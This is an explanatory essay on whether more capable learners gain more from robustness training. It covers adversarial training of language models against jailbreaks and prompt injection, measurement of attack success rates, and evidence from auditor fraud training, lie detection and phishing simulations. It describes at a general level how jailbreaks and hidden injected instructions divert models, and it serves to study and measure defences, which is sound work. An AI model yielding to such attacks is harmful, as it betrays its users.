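# Whether greater capability raises the payoff from robustness training

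## The claim and how a training payoff is measured

Robustness training is any training meant to help a person or a machine withstand deliberate attack. Accounting firms teach auditors to look for signs of fraud, employers send their staff mock phishing emails, and companies that build language models (programs that learn to produce text from large bodies of writing) train them to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones. Such training differs from ordinary teaching because an attacker is trying to make the learner fail and can change tactics.

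General ability protects against such opponents only inconsistently. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on models of many sizes. Before any safety training, the larger models resisted better on some tasks and no better on others. A more hopeful claim is that capability may raise the payoff from training even if it does little by itself. Capability here means how well a person or model performs across tasks in general, and payoff means the fall in successful attacks that a given amount of training produces.

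The claim that greater capability raises the payoff from robustness training is, in statistical terms, a claim about an interaction. Let S(c, t) be the share of attacks that succeed against a target of capability c, with t = 0 before training and t = 1 after. Comparing S(high, 0) with S(low, 0) tests only whether capability protects a model before training. Testing whether capability raises the payoff requires comparing the drop from S(high, 0) to S(high, 1) with the drop from S(low, 0) to S(low, 1). A study that attacks only trained models, or only untrained ones, provides two of the four values needed.

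### Three readings of the claim

"More capable learners do better out of robustness training" can mean that they end up more robust, so that S(high, 1) is below S(low, 1). This reading is the easiest to confirm but the least informative about training, because a more capable learner that started out more robust could finish more robust even if the training did nothing.

The claim can also mean that more capable models gain more from the same training, which is an interaction between capability and training. The hard part of testing this is removing the advantage those models had before training from the comparison.

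A higher payoff can also mean that the training costs less relative to the learner's budget. To measure this, one fixes a target, such as attack success under 10%, and estimates the cost of reaching it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models that cost as B = aN^α, where N is capability and the cost exponent α determines how fast the cost grows. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that hardening takes a shrinking share of it. With an illustrative exponent of 0.5, a model with an N 100 times larger costs 10 times as much to harden, so hardening takes a tenth of the budget share it took for the smaller model.

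Each reading of the claim can be true while another is false. If training halves attack success for every model, from 60% to 30% for a small one and from 20% to 10% for a large one, the large model ends up more robust, but its proportional gain is the same as the small model's. The result can also depend on how training effort is measured. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given robustness (better sample efficiency) but more total computation (worse compute efficiency).

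### What stands in for capability

Nobody measures capability directly. For models, Canale lists three proxies: parameter count (the number of adjustable weights in the model), training compute (the arithmetic used to train it) and a benchmark score for capability. These can rank models very differently. Before any attack, the smallest model that Howe and colleagues used from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion parameters, picked the more helpful of two conversations 67.0% of the time. An 11.6-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studying scale, did so 60.9% of the time. Parameter count ranks models reasonably well within a family but poorly across families.

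Even within a model family, the comparison depends on what else grew along with parameter count. Every Pythia model trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens (word fragments), so ten times the parameters means about ten times the pretraining compute. Developers who follow the compute-optimal recipe that Canale cites increase the data in proportion to the parameters, so ten times the parameters means roughly a hundred times the compute. The compute needed for robustness training may therefore look large relative to parameter count but modest relative to pretraining compute.

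### Attacks, and how researchers count them

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the target fail, such as a forged invoice, a lie in an interview, or a doctored message to a chatbot. Two kinds are common in work on language models. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, meant to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection and may never notice it.

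The standard defense in this literature is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model to find inputs it fails on, train it to respond correctly to those inputs, and then attack it again.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the target fail, counted only on cases it would otherwise get right. This restriction matters most when capability varies, because without it a lack of ability could be mistaken for a lack of robustness. A weak spam filter, for example, misjudges many emails even without an attack, so Howe and colleagues excluded those emails. For open-ended requests, they had a second language model judge the answers and counted only requests that the target had refused before the attack.

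Under that rule, the two attack success rates are measured on different sets of requests, because the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested refused about 56% of the harmful requests before any attack and the 14-billion-parameter one refused about 98%. The small model's set probably leans toward the obviously harmful requests.

Success rates from different studies are even harder to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points to prompts that researchers wrongly label harmful and to automated judges whose criterion for success differs from the one that matters. One jailbreak evaluation reported success above 80% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, a conclusion the paper rejects as resting on invalid measurement. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that researchers tend to publish the result from their attack's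 best setting. If one attack depends heavily on its settings and another does not, their best results are not comparable. The "before" and "after" rates for a training payoff should therefore come from the same study, with the same attack, requests and judge.

### Suspicion and discernment

Attack success also measures only half of a model's performance, since a model that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks but useless. Signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer tells a signal from noise, splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity is the ability to tell attacks from honest cases, and response bias is a general lean toward suspicion or trust.

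*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the scheme to models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. System prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) changed models' overall tendency to refuse more than their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the same formulas, which need only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Sensitivity is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), and bias is c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)], where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stronger tendency toward suspicion. The figures below are invented.

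| | Attacks flagged (hits) | Honest cases flagged (false alarms) | Attack success | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 40% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After training that only breeds suspicion | 90% | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| After training that improves discernment | 90% | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Both kinds of training cut attack success from 40% to 10%. One of them taught the learner nothing about attacks, which is apparent only from the honest cases, where false alarms quadrupled. A reduction in attack success should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate. Canale's protocol includes a maximum rate of refusals on harmless prompts in its safety target, so that refusing everything cannot count as success.

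### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large model go through the same adversarial training, and researchers attack both in the same way before and after. The attack success rate falls from 90% to 30% for the small model and from 60% to 10% for the large one. The small model's rate falls by more percentage points, but the large model's falls by a larger proportion.

| Measure of the gain | Small model | Large model | Larger gain |
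|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 60 | 50 | Small |
| Attack success before, divided by after | 3 | 6 | Large |
| Odds of success before, divided by after | 21 | 13.5 | Small |
| Share of attacks resisted after, divided by before | 7 | 2.25 | Small |

The odds are successful attacks per failed attack. Training reduced them from 9:1 to 3:7 for the small model, a factor of 21, and from 3:2 to 1:9 for the large model, a factor of 13.5. Every row is correct. The large model resisted attacks better before and after training, so the only dispute is over how much the training helped.

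The bottom row uses the same data as the ratio above it but counts resisted attacks instead of successful ones. The problem is well known in epidemiology, where *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes each measure as a rule for carrying an effect from one group to another. Applying the small model's payoff to the large model's starting attack success rate of 60% shows how the measures disagree. The large model's rate should have fallen to 0% by percentage points, 20% by ratio and about 6.7% by odds. It actually fell to 10%, which is lower, and so better, than the ratio forecast but worse than the other two. Carrying over the sevenfold rise in resisted attacks would have the large model resisting 280% of attacks, which is impossible.

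The measured payoff also depends on the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions that researchers draw from a single benchmark. If an attacker gets ten independent tries per request against the invented models, and the attack counts as a success when any try works, training lowers attack success from almost 100% to 97% on the small model and from almost 100% to 65% on the large one. The small model's drop, which was 10 percentage points larger than the large model's, is now more than 30 points smaller, even though the models and the training are the same.

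There are decent arguments for each measure. The drop in percentage points shows how much harm training prevents. Out of 1,000 single attempts, training prevents 600 successful attacks on the small model and 500 on the large one. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, recommends the difference scale for most policy questions for similar reasons. The ratio shows how much harder training makes the attacker's task. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success rises from 1.1 to 3.3 against the small model and from 1.7 to 10 against the large one.

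A causal argument dating back to the biostatistician Mindel Sheps in 1958 also supports the ratio. If a treatment rescues a fixed fraction of the people who would otherwise fall ill and harms nobody, the risk ratio stays the same in groups with very different starting risks, while other measures generally do not. The equivalent for robustness training would be blocking a fixed fraction of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Huitfeldt and colleagues warn that the assumptions are strong. One of them, that rescue doesn't depend on the starting risk, looks doubtful here because a capable model may already resist the crude attacks, leaving the hard ones.

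Forecasts made in odds always stay between 0% and 100%, and odds suit data that cluster near either end. Howe and colleagues plot attack success on a log-odds axis and describe large and small models as improving at similar rates. Equal steps on that axis are usually unequal in percentage points when the starting rates differ, so the same curves could show one size gaining more in percentage points.

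The claim that the effect of training depends on capability is nearly empty. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. So if training and capability each change attack success at all, they will interact on at least one of these scales. An informative claim must specify the direction of the interaction and the scale, which is why Bulbulia advises researchers to state the scale before they estimate anything.

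### What would count as evidence

Testing the end-state reading means giving models of several sizes, or people of differing ability, the same training, attacking them with equal effort, and checking whether the more capable ones fail less often at the same false-alarm rate. Evidence against this reading would be that the more capable group failed as often as the rest, or that its lead disappeared once attackers put in more effort. A lead that existed before training supports this reading but not the other two.

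The larger gain is harder to establish. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a methods paper from developmental psychology, an order-preserving rescaling of the outcome can remove an interaction unless the lines on its graph cross. The lines for the invented models do not cross, because the large one leads throughout, and their gains are exactly equal on some scale between the ratio and the odds.

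The convincing case would be a large model that starts level with a small one, or behind it, and finishes ahead. If both start at 80% and the large one falls to 10% while the small one stops at 30%, the large one gained more by every measure in the table. Size brings no head start on some tasks, and Howe and colleagues found none when models had to say which of two words is longer. A more capable group that starts ahead and finishes behind would refute the claim that more capable models gain more just as firmly. Between those cases, a study can support the claim only on a measure chosen in advance, and if the measures disagree, it should report all of them.

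Measuring how relative compute changes with model size takes more than two sizes, because a power law can be fitted exactly through any two points. Canale asks for at least five sizes over a hundredfold range, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. An exponent clearly below that of the budget supports the relative-compute reading, and one at or above it counts against that reading. If models of some sizes never reach the target, the compute used on them gives only a lower bound on what they need.

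## Fraud and skepticism training for auditors

Auditors are a natural group in which to study robustness training for people, because they regularly face deception and accounting firms already train them for it. An external auditor comes from an outside firm, checks a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Sometimes a manager or employee has falsified the records and hopes the auditor won't notice. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. The fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of them and made no attempt at concealment in only 11%.

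### What auditors must do about fraud

Auditors must give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the statements. According to *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments* (Enget, 2015), an auditor skilled at detecting fraud assesses the risk of it, changes the audit plan to test for specific schemes, gathers enough evidence and decides whether that evidence is conclusive. The Center for Audit Quality (2024), a US industry body, suggests thinking about the risk in terms of the fraud triangle, which consists of a pressure to commit fraud, an opportunity and a rationalization.

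If auditors overlook signs of fraud, their firm may approve false accounts. But testing for every conceivable scheme would be unrealistic and expensive, and auditors call this excess over-auditing. Chui (2010), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, cites a 1994 survey in which over 71% of investors wanted absolute assurance that the accounts contained no material fraud. Auditing standards promise much less, and state that an audit rarely involves authenticating documents and that auditors are not experts in doing so.

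Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012) point out in *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?* that most auditors have little or no direct experience of fraud. Most clients are presumably honest, and the dishonest ones hide what they do. An auditor who misses a fraud may never hear about it, so auditors learn little from ordinary work about what fraud looks like. Firms use training to give them that experience second-hand.

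### How researchers measure skepticism

American auditing standards describe professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. Some treat it as a personality trait and use questionnaires. The best known is Kathy Hurtt's 2010 professional skepticism scale, on which people rate themselves for a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, autonomy and self-esteem. Other researchers look at what auditors conclude. *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) describes this approach as treating auditors as more skeptical if they think the accounts are more likely to be misstated, or if they demand more evidence before accepting them.

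An auditor who rated every client as a probable fraud would do very well by that definition, so it may capture response bias alone.

Hurtt's scale avoids this problem, but it is unclear how well it predicts what auditors do. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) published a review of research from 2013 to 2015 that covers two relevant studies. In an experiment by Hurtt and colleagues, auditors with higher trait scores found more inconsistencies in audit files. Quadackers and colleagues compared two conceptions of skepticism, neutrality, which assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty, and presumptive doubt, which leans toward dishonesty. Presumptive doubt better predicted skeptical judgments, such as auditors' estimates of the likelihood of fraud. That result is nearly circular, and it doesn't show that the judgments were correct.

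*Duality in skepticism* (Blum and Hatfield, 2025) treats judgment and action as different elements of skepticism. An auditor may notice that an invoice looks wrong and still decide not to pursue it. Training could improve auditors' judgment without changing their actions, or the reverse.

### What the training experiments found

Even half an hour of training seems to help auditors spot warning signs. Bierstaker and colleagues gave 369 experienced auditors a complex simulated audit with 15 planted red flags. Of these, 143 attended a 30-minute session on fraud risk, while the other 226 spent the half hour learning about general internal control risk, the risk that a company's own checks will fail. The fraud group identified significantly more red flags and knew more about fraud risk. The session took up less than 1% of a 64-hour training program.

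The comparison group also received training, so the gain probably doesn't come from just attending a session. But participants would also find more of the planted signs if they flagged more of everything.

A whole course has a lasting effect, though it may make students too suspicious. *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism and Fraud-Related Judgments* (Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor, 2011) studied students who took a course in forensic accounting, which investigates fraud. The researchers inferred from the students' risk assessments that the course had made them more skeptical, and the effect was still present seven months later. The trained students generally rated fraud-risk factors more relevant than a panel of experts did, whereas untrained students rated them significantly less relevant. If the experts were right, the course took students from not suspicious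 enough to somewhat too suspicious. Whether that is an improvement depends on which group was further from the panel and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The clearest evidence of better judgment comes from training in general reasoning. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) studied lower-level auditors on tasks that involve explaining unusual patterns in a company's figures. They trained one group in divergent thinking, which means generating many possible explanations. They trained another group in both divergent and convergent thinking, which means then discarding the explanations that are not feasible, and compared the two groups with a control group. Divergent thinking alone raised the number and quality of explanations. Adding convergent thinking improved the explanations further and made the auditors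 more likely to generate and choose the correct one.

Extra suspicion would not help much on that test, since it has a right answer. But the evidence in the experiment was merely unusual. A fraudster would also supply a convincing innocent explanation, and auditors who have learned to weigh explanations might well accept it.

Some international audit firms have tried giving staff Hurtt's skepticism scale, telling them their scores, and prompting low scorers to be more skeptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested the effects of the score and the prompt separately. Their participants completed the scale and, one week later, examined two simulated accounts receivable exceptions, in which a customer's reply about what it owes doesn't match the client's books.

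The complete practice led participants to take more skeptical actions and to judge more accurately than a control group, but each part produced only one of these effects. Learning their score made people do more work without improving their accuracy, and the prompt improved accuracy without adding work. The score did not predict how skeptically people behaved, which suggests that the firms were giving inaccurate feedback. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Saiewitz works, the practice may benefit people with low trait skepticism but have unintended consequences for those who are already skeptical. Two exceptions per person make for a coarse test of accuracy, but the experiment is valuable because it scored accuracy and effort separately. Measuring only skeptical actions would have favored giving people their scores, even though that did not improve accuracy.

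Most of the other evidence is harder to classify. A typical example is *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, which describes an experiment on 89 auditors. Some used the fraud triangle, and others used the fraud diamond, which adds the fraudster's personal capability as a fourth element. Auditors with the diamond rated the risk of fraud significantly higher, but a longer list of things to worry about could easily raise the ratings for an honest company too. The experiment varied whether the chief executive was a high or a low risk, so better judgment would show up as a rise concentrated in the high-risk cases.

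Fraud stories may teach auditors more than checklists do. *Fraud Risk Assessment* summarizes two experiments in which Bierstaker, Hanes-Downey, Rose and Thibodeau (2018) compared a traditional checklist with a one-page narrative of a fraud from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Novice auditors who read fraud stories organized their knowledge more like experts. This is learning about fraud rather than greater wariness of clients, but it isn't a direct measure of whether auditors detect fraud.

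Prompts and training do not always work. In a 2014 experiment by Brazel and colleagues that IFAC reviewed, auditors were generally insensitive to a fraud red flag, and a prompt to help them identify it worked only when they already considered the engagement a high fraud risk. Strand and Lancaster (2001), in *An experimental assessment of business students' performance*, found that neither fraud training from an employer nor part-time work experience helped students recognize that an organization had become more vulnerable to employee theft. IFAC's reviewers found few studies of how training develops skepticism, so a handful of successful programs is weak evidence for general claims.

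What senior people say to a team may matter as much as a formal course. Carpenter and Reimers, also in IFAC's review, found that when the partner in charge of an audit strongly emphasized skepticism, managers identified fraud risk factors and chose relevant tests more effectively and efficiently. The gain in efficiency suggests that the managers became more discerning, since a general rise in suspicion would have slowed them down.

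Auditors change their plans less in response to fraud risk in real audits than in laboratory studies. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors* followed 202 clients of three large firms for two years under an older American fraud standard. Auditors altered their procedures or assigned more experienced staff in 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's. These figures can't show whether the auditors did too little, because many risk factors are harmless and require no change to the plan.

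### Fraud specialists and the problem of selection

Fraud specialists, such as forensic accountants, have far more training in fraud than ordinary auditors, but they also do a different job. Chui writes that auditors look for documents that support a transaction, whereas specialists try to find out whether it took place, because a fraudster can leave a perfect paper trail. Specialists authenticate documents, interview staff and must reach a definite conclusion about whether there was fraud.

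Enget compared 40 auditors and 10 forensic professionals, who varied in their fraud experience, education, training and certifications. She used one case with a financial statement fraud and one without, and judged the answers against those of a benchmark panel.

People with fraud certifications were better at assessing the risk of fraud but no better at changing the audit plan to deal with it. Plans did improve with experience of specific fraud-related tasks. On average, certified people over-audited, as one would expect from added suspicion, and so did people of higher rank. Participants given the honest case tended to under-audit.

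A sample of 50 people is small for so many comparisons. There is also a selection problem because people choose to become fraud examiners, and those who do may have been better at spotting fraud, or more interested in it, before their first course. Employers then choose whom to put on fraud cases. The certified group's advantage could come from the training, from the kind of person who seeks it out, or from both.

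Chui's experiment avoids this by assigning people the specialist's way of thinking. Chui put 85 senior-level accounting students into either a fraud specialist mindset or an ordinary audit mindset, then had them assess a case with high or low fraud risk. Chui concluded that adopting the specialist mindset can improve risk assessment, and found preliminary evidence that it also changes how people mentally represent the problem.

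The students had not selected themselves for fraud work, so at least part of the specialists' edge could come from how they approach the records. This doesn't show that training produces expertise, because a mindset induced just before a task may disappear soon after it, and results from students may not hold for working auditors. An audit firm could learn more by using a lottery to fill a certification course that has more applicants than places.

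### How frauds come to light

Outside the laboratory, tips expose more frauds than any other detection method. They exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 report, the same share as in 2024. Over half of the tips came from employees and a fifth from customers. Internal audit, a company's own checking department, exposed 15% of the frauds, and management review 13%. External audits exposed no more than 3%, although 83% of the victim organizations had one.

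The low figure for external audits is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because about 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of assets, with a median loss of $100,000, which can be immaterial in a large company's accounts. Financial statement fraud, which concerns external auditors most directly, appeared in only 6% of cases, though its median loss was $1 million. Still, the figures suggest that training the people who work alongside fraudsters might expose more fraud than training external auditors.

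In ACFE's data, organizations that trained employees about fraud had a median loss of $85,000, compared with $141,000 for those that didn't, and they discovered the fraud after 12 months instead of 15. But these are correlations, and all 18 anti-fraud controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. A code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, more than the 40% for employee training. Employee support programs were associated with a 36% lower loss, although they don't investigate anyone. Well-run organizations probably adopt many of these measures together and lose less for a variety of reasons.

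ACFE also concludes that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud if their organization provided training. Its evidence is that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received fraud training and 29% had not. However, 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so trained people would have supplied about two thirds of these tips even if the training had done nothing. Adjusting for this reduces the advantage to a factor of about 1.2 (71/67 divided by 29/33). Organization size might explain the remainder, because 77% of organizations with at least 100 employees provide the training, against 25% of smaller ones, and a larger workplace has more potential witnesses.

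These data exclude false alarms. ACFE collects cases that its members investigated as frauds, so if training at a company led to a hundred unfounded accusations for every true one, only the true one would appear. The survey can therefore only weakly support the claim that training makes people more willing to report fraud, and it cannot show whether training makes their reports more accurate.

### Experience and incentives

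Training may give auditors second-hand experience of fraud, but years of uneventful audits may teach them not to expect it. In an experiment with professional auditors, Payne and Ramsay (2005), *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, found that staff auditors, the most junior, were more skeptical than seniors, who rank above them. Participants led to expect a low risk of fraud were less skeptical than a control group given no information about the risk, while those led to expect a moderate or high risk were generally more skeptical than the control group. However, seniors who expected a high risk were no more skeptical than seniors who knew nothing about it.

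Payne and Ramsay measured skepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was, though they accept that others may define it differently. By that measure the seniors had become more trusting. This may be reasonable, because an auditor who has dealt with dozens of honest clients has good reason to expect the next one to be honest. Their indifference to a warning is more worrying, because a senior who knows the risk is high ought to believe the client less.

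IFAC's reviewers, by contrast, concluded that experience generally brings more skepticism. However, one study they cover, by Sargent, found that auditors with low or average trait skepticism start out highly skeptical, become less so in mid-career, and become more skeptical again later. These findings may conflict partly because studies treat years of service as a measure of fraud knowledge. In Enget's sample, people of higher rank were more likely to over-audit, while experience with fraud-related tasks made audit plans more effective.

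Firms also teach their staff through what they reward and punish. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel and colleagues (2021) use the term "costly skepticism" for reasonable inquiries that incur costs but uncover no fraud or error. Following up a red flag can put an audit over budget, delay other work and strain relations with the client. Most red flags have innocent explanations, so costly skepticism is the usual result of doing the job properly. Suppose, for illustration, that one red flag in 50 points to a real fraud. An auditor who investigates all 50 will find nothing 49 times. A supervisor who judges by results then has 49 occasions to mark that auditor down and one to praise them, while a colleague who ignores all 50 will probably escape criticism unless the fraud surfaces.

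Brazel and colleagues tested whether rewards would correct this. They gave 112 practicing auditors with three to five years' experience an audit scenario that contained a minor, moderate or severe red flag, and told half of them that they had earlier been rewarded for costly skepticism. Those told of a reward were less likely to act on the red flag. Their questionnaire answers afterwards showed that the reward had surprised them, and they reasoned that they had been lucky and should not take the risk again.

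In a further experiment with 36 professional auditors and 52 accounting graduate students, the professionals reacted the same way, but the rewarded students became more likely to follow up. Joe Brazel, the lead author, takes this as evidence that practicing auditors have learned on the job to expect no credit for skepticism. That is plausible, although students also differ from auditors in other ways, including age and knowledge of what an audit costs. In the last experiment, the researchers told half of 71 accounting students that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. This increased both the identification and investigation of red flags more than the one-off reward had.

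Every scenario contained a red flag, so the experiments could not show whether students with a supportive supervisor would also pursue harmless oddities. Still, the results suggest that a firm's spending on fraud training may not improve its audits if supervisors penalize fruitless inquiries, because an auditor who has learned to recognize a red flag may still choose not to pursue it.

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2025), in *Who Rewards Appropriate Levels of Professional Skepticism?*, cite research suggesting that audit supervisors often punish staff for being skeptical, so doing their duty to investors can hurt auditors' careers. In their own study, participants evaluated a junior auditor who had reported a red flag and investigated it appropriately. The ability to suspend judgment was one of only three participant characteristics, out of 19 examined, that were strongly associated with willingness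 to reward the junior. It is also one of the six components of Hurtt's scale, so the scale may be more useful for choosing supervisors than for telling staff how skeptical they are.

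## Training people to spot lies and phishing

Many of the auditor experiments included no honest cases, so researchers could not tell whether participants had become better judges or only more suspicious. In lie detection studies, volunteers usually judge statements from both liars and people telling the truth, so researchers can count the honest people they disbelieve as well as the lies they miss.

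### How well people do without training

Untrained people detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, pools results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to judge statements true. Under signal detection theory, those two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, where zero would mean no ability to tell lies from truths.

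### What lie-detection training achieves

Some courses teach people to watch for behavior such as fidgeting or a raised voice. Others teach them to focus on what the speaker says, including how much detail a story contains. Some only tell trainees after each judgment whether they were right.

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, reviews three meta-analyses, all of which found that training improves accuracy. In Frank and Feeley (2003), accuracy rose from 54% to 58%, an effect size of 0.41 (the gain divided by how much individuals typically vary). Driskell (2012) pooled 16 studies with 2,847 trainees and found an effect of 0.50. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016), the largest of the three, covers 30 studies and found a smaller effect of 0.33, or about three more correct judgments in every hundred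 if people vary as much as in Frank and Feeley's data. Courses on verbal content worked best, while feedback and training in body language or tone of voice had only small effects.

Eleven of the studies that Hauch and colleagues pooled let them measure accuracy on lies and truths separately. Training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 and of truths by only 0.06. If it had simply made people more suspicious, they would have become worse at recognizing truths, so the trainees seem to have learned something. However, when courses taught the signs of truth instead of lying, only accuracy on truths improved. Trainees probably lean toward whichever answer their course was about.

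Levine also reports the accuracy of trained and untrained people in percentages, so we can estimate how much of the gain comes from suspicion. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures. A lower c means more suspicion.

| | Lies called lies (hits) | Truths called lies (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Trained | 55% | 44% | 0.28 | 0.01 |

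Training improved sensitivity from a very low base and removed the lean toward trust. By the same formulas, the loss of that lean alone would have raised the share of lies caught from 49% to 53% and the share of truths judged to be lies from 42% to 46%, so about two thirds of the extra lies caught came from greater suspicion. This estimate is rough because it relies on averages across studies. The percentages also imply an overall gain of two points instead of four, perhaps because not every study reported lies and truths separately.

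Even the gain in accuracy may have little to do with what the courses teach. In a series of experiments in 2005, Levine and colleagues compared untrained people with people trained on valid cues and people trained on bogus ones. When the researchers took the valid cues from the recordings used in the test, which no real course could do, trainees reached 58% accuracy, against 50% for the untrained group. People trained on bogus cues reached 56%. Both courses made people call more statements lies. Trainees may have paid closer attention, or tried harder, after being told they had learned something.

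### Why the cues are weak

People across many cultures believe that liars avoid eye contact, but a 2003 meta-analysis that Levine cites found practically no difference in eye contact between liars and truth-tellers across 32 studies. The cues it did find were weak. Liars gave somewhat fewer details (an effect size of 0.30) and spoke at a slightly higher pitch (0.21).

Individual studies keep finding strong cues to lying, yet no cue is nearly as strong when researchers average it over many studies. Hartwig and Bond (2014), also in Levine's review, pooled 125 reports and found that the cues in a typical study could together separate lies from truths about 68% of the time. Most of that predictive power came from a single cue.

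Levine's explanation is that the cues that reveal a lie vary by speaker and situation. The recordings in his 2005 experiments came from two people, who differed far more from each other than either one's lies differed from their truths. In the first experiment, three of the four cues taught in the valid course pointed the wrong way for those recordings, and its trainees did worse than people with no training. The 68% is also inflated, because the statistical software chooses the weights that best fit one set of recordings, and those weights fail on another.

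If Levine is right, teaching people a list of cues works poorly, and training them in how to question people may work better. He cites a randomized trial at international airports in which security agents had two weeks of training in either spotting suspicious behavior or actively questioning passengers about what they said. Agents who looked for suspicious behavior caught 3% of the mock passengers sent to deceive them, while those who asked questions caught about two thirds. These hit rates don't show how many genuine travelers each group wrongly suspected.

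### Phishing trials in the workplace

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and immediately show a training page to anyone who falls for one, a practice called embedded training. The simulated emails also let employers measure how well staff resist deception when they aren't expecting a test.

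This training is hard to evaluate because the people who receive it are the ones who have just failed a test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one simulated email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Much of this gap reflects differences between the two groups of employees. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behavior, the researchers estimated that a click and its training page together raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The university had no randomized untrained group, so even the adjusted estimate cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

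A trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, did include a control group. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report on 19,789 employees who received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. The organization randomly assigned them to the control group or to one of four kinds of training. Control group members who clicked saw only an error page. The others saw a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, either of which could be generic or tailored to the email that had fooled them.

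Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. Averaging the rates for the ten emails gives about 13.8% for the control group and 12.0% for the trained groups. After adjusting for the email, the month and past failures, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. The effect is probably real, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can email many people. If 20 employees received an email and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would fall from about 95% to 92%.

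The choice of email mattered far more than the training. An email about a change in vacation policy fooled 31% of recipients, while one about an Outlook password fooled under 2%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked a phishing link at least once.

Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than others assigned interactive training. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. They reason that if employees who finished their training were simply more conscientious, those who finished a static page should have done better too. But answering every question takes more commitment than scrolling to the end of a page, so the employees who completed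 interactive sessions may have been more careful than those who completed static pages.

The medical center also required all employees to take general security training every year. Employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison would not detect a benefit that never faded, but earlier research suggests that such knowledge fades within months.

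The largest earlier trial found that embedded training did harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the untrained half, or about 6.1% of emails against 5.2%. They also took dangerous actions, such as submitting their passwords, more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

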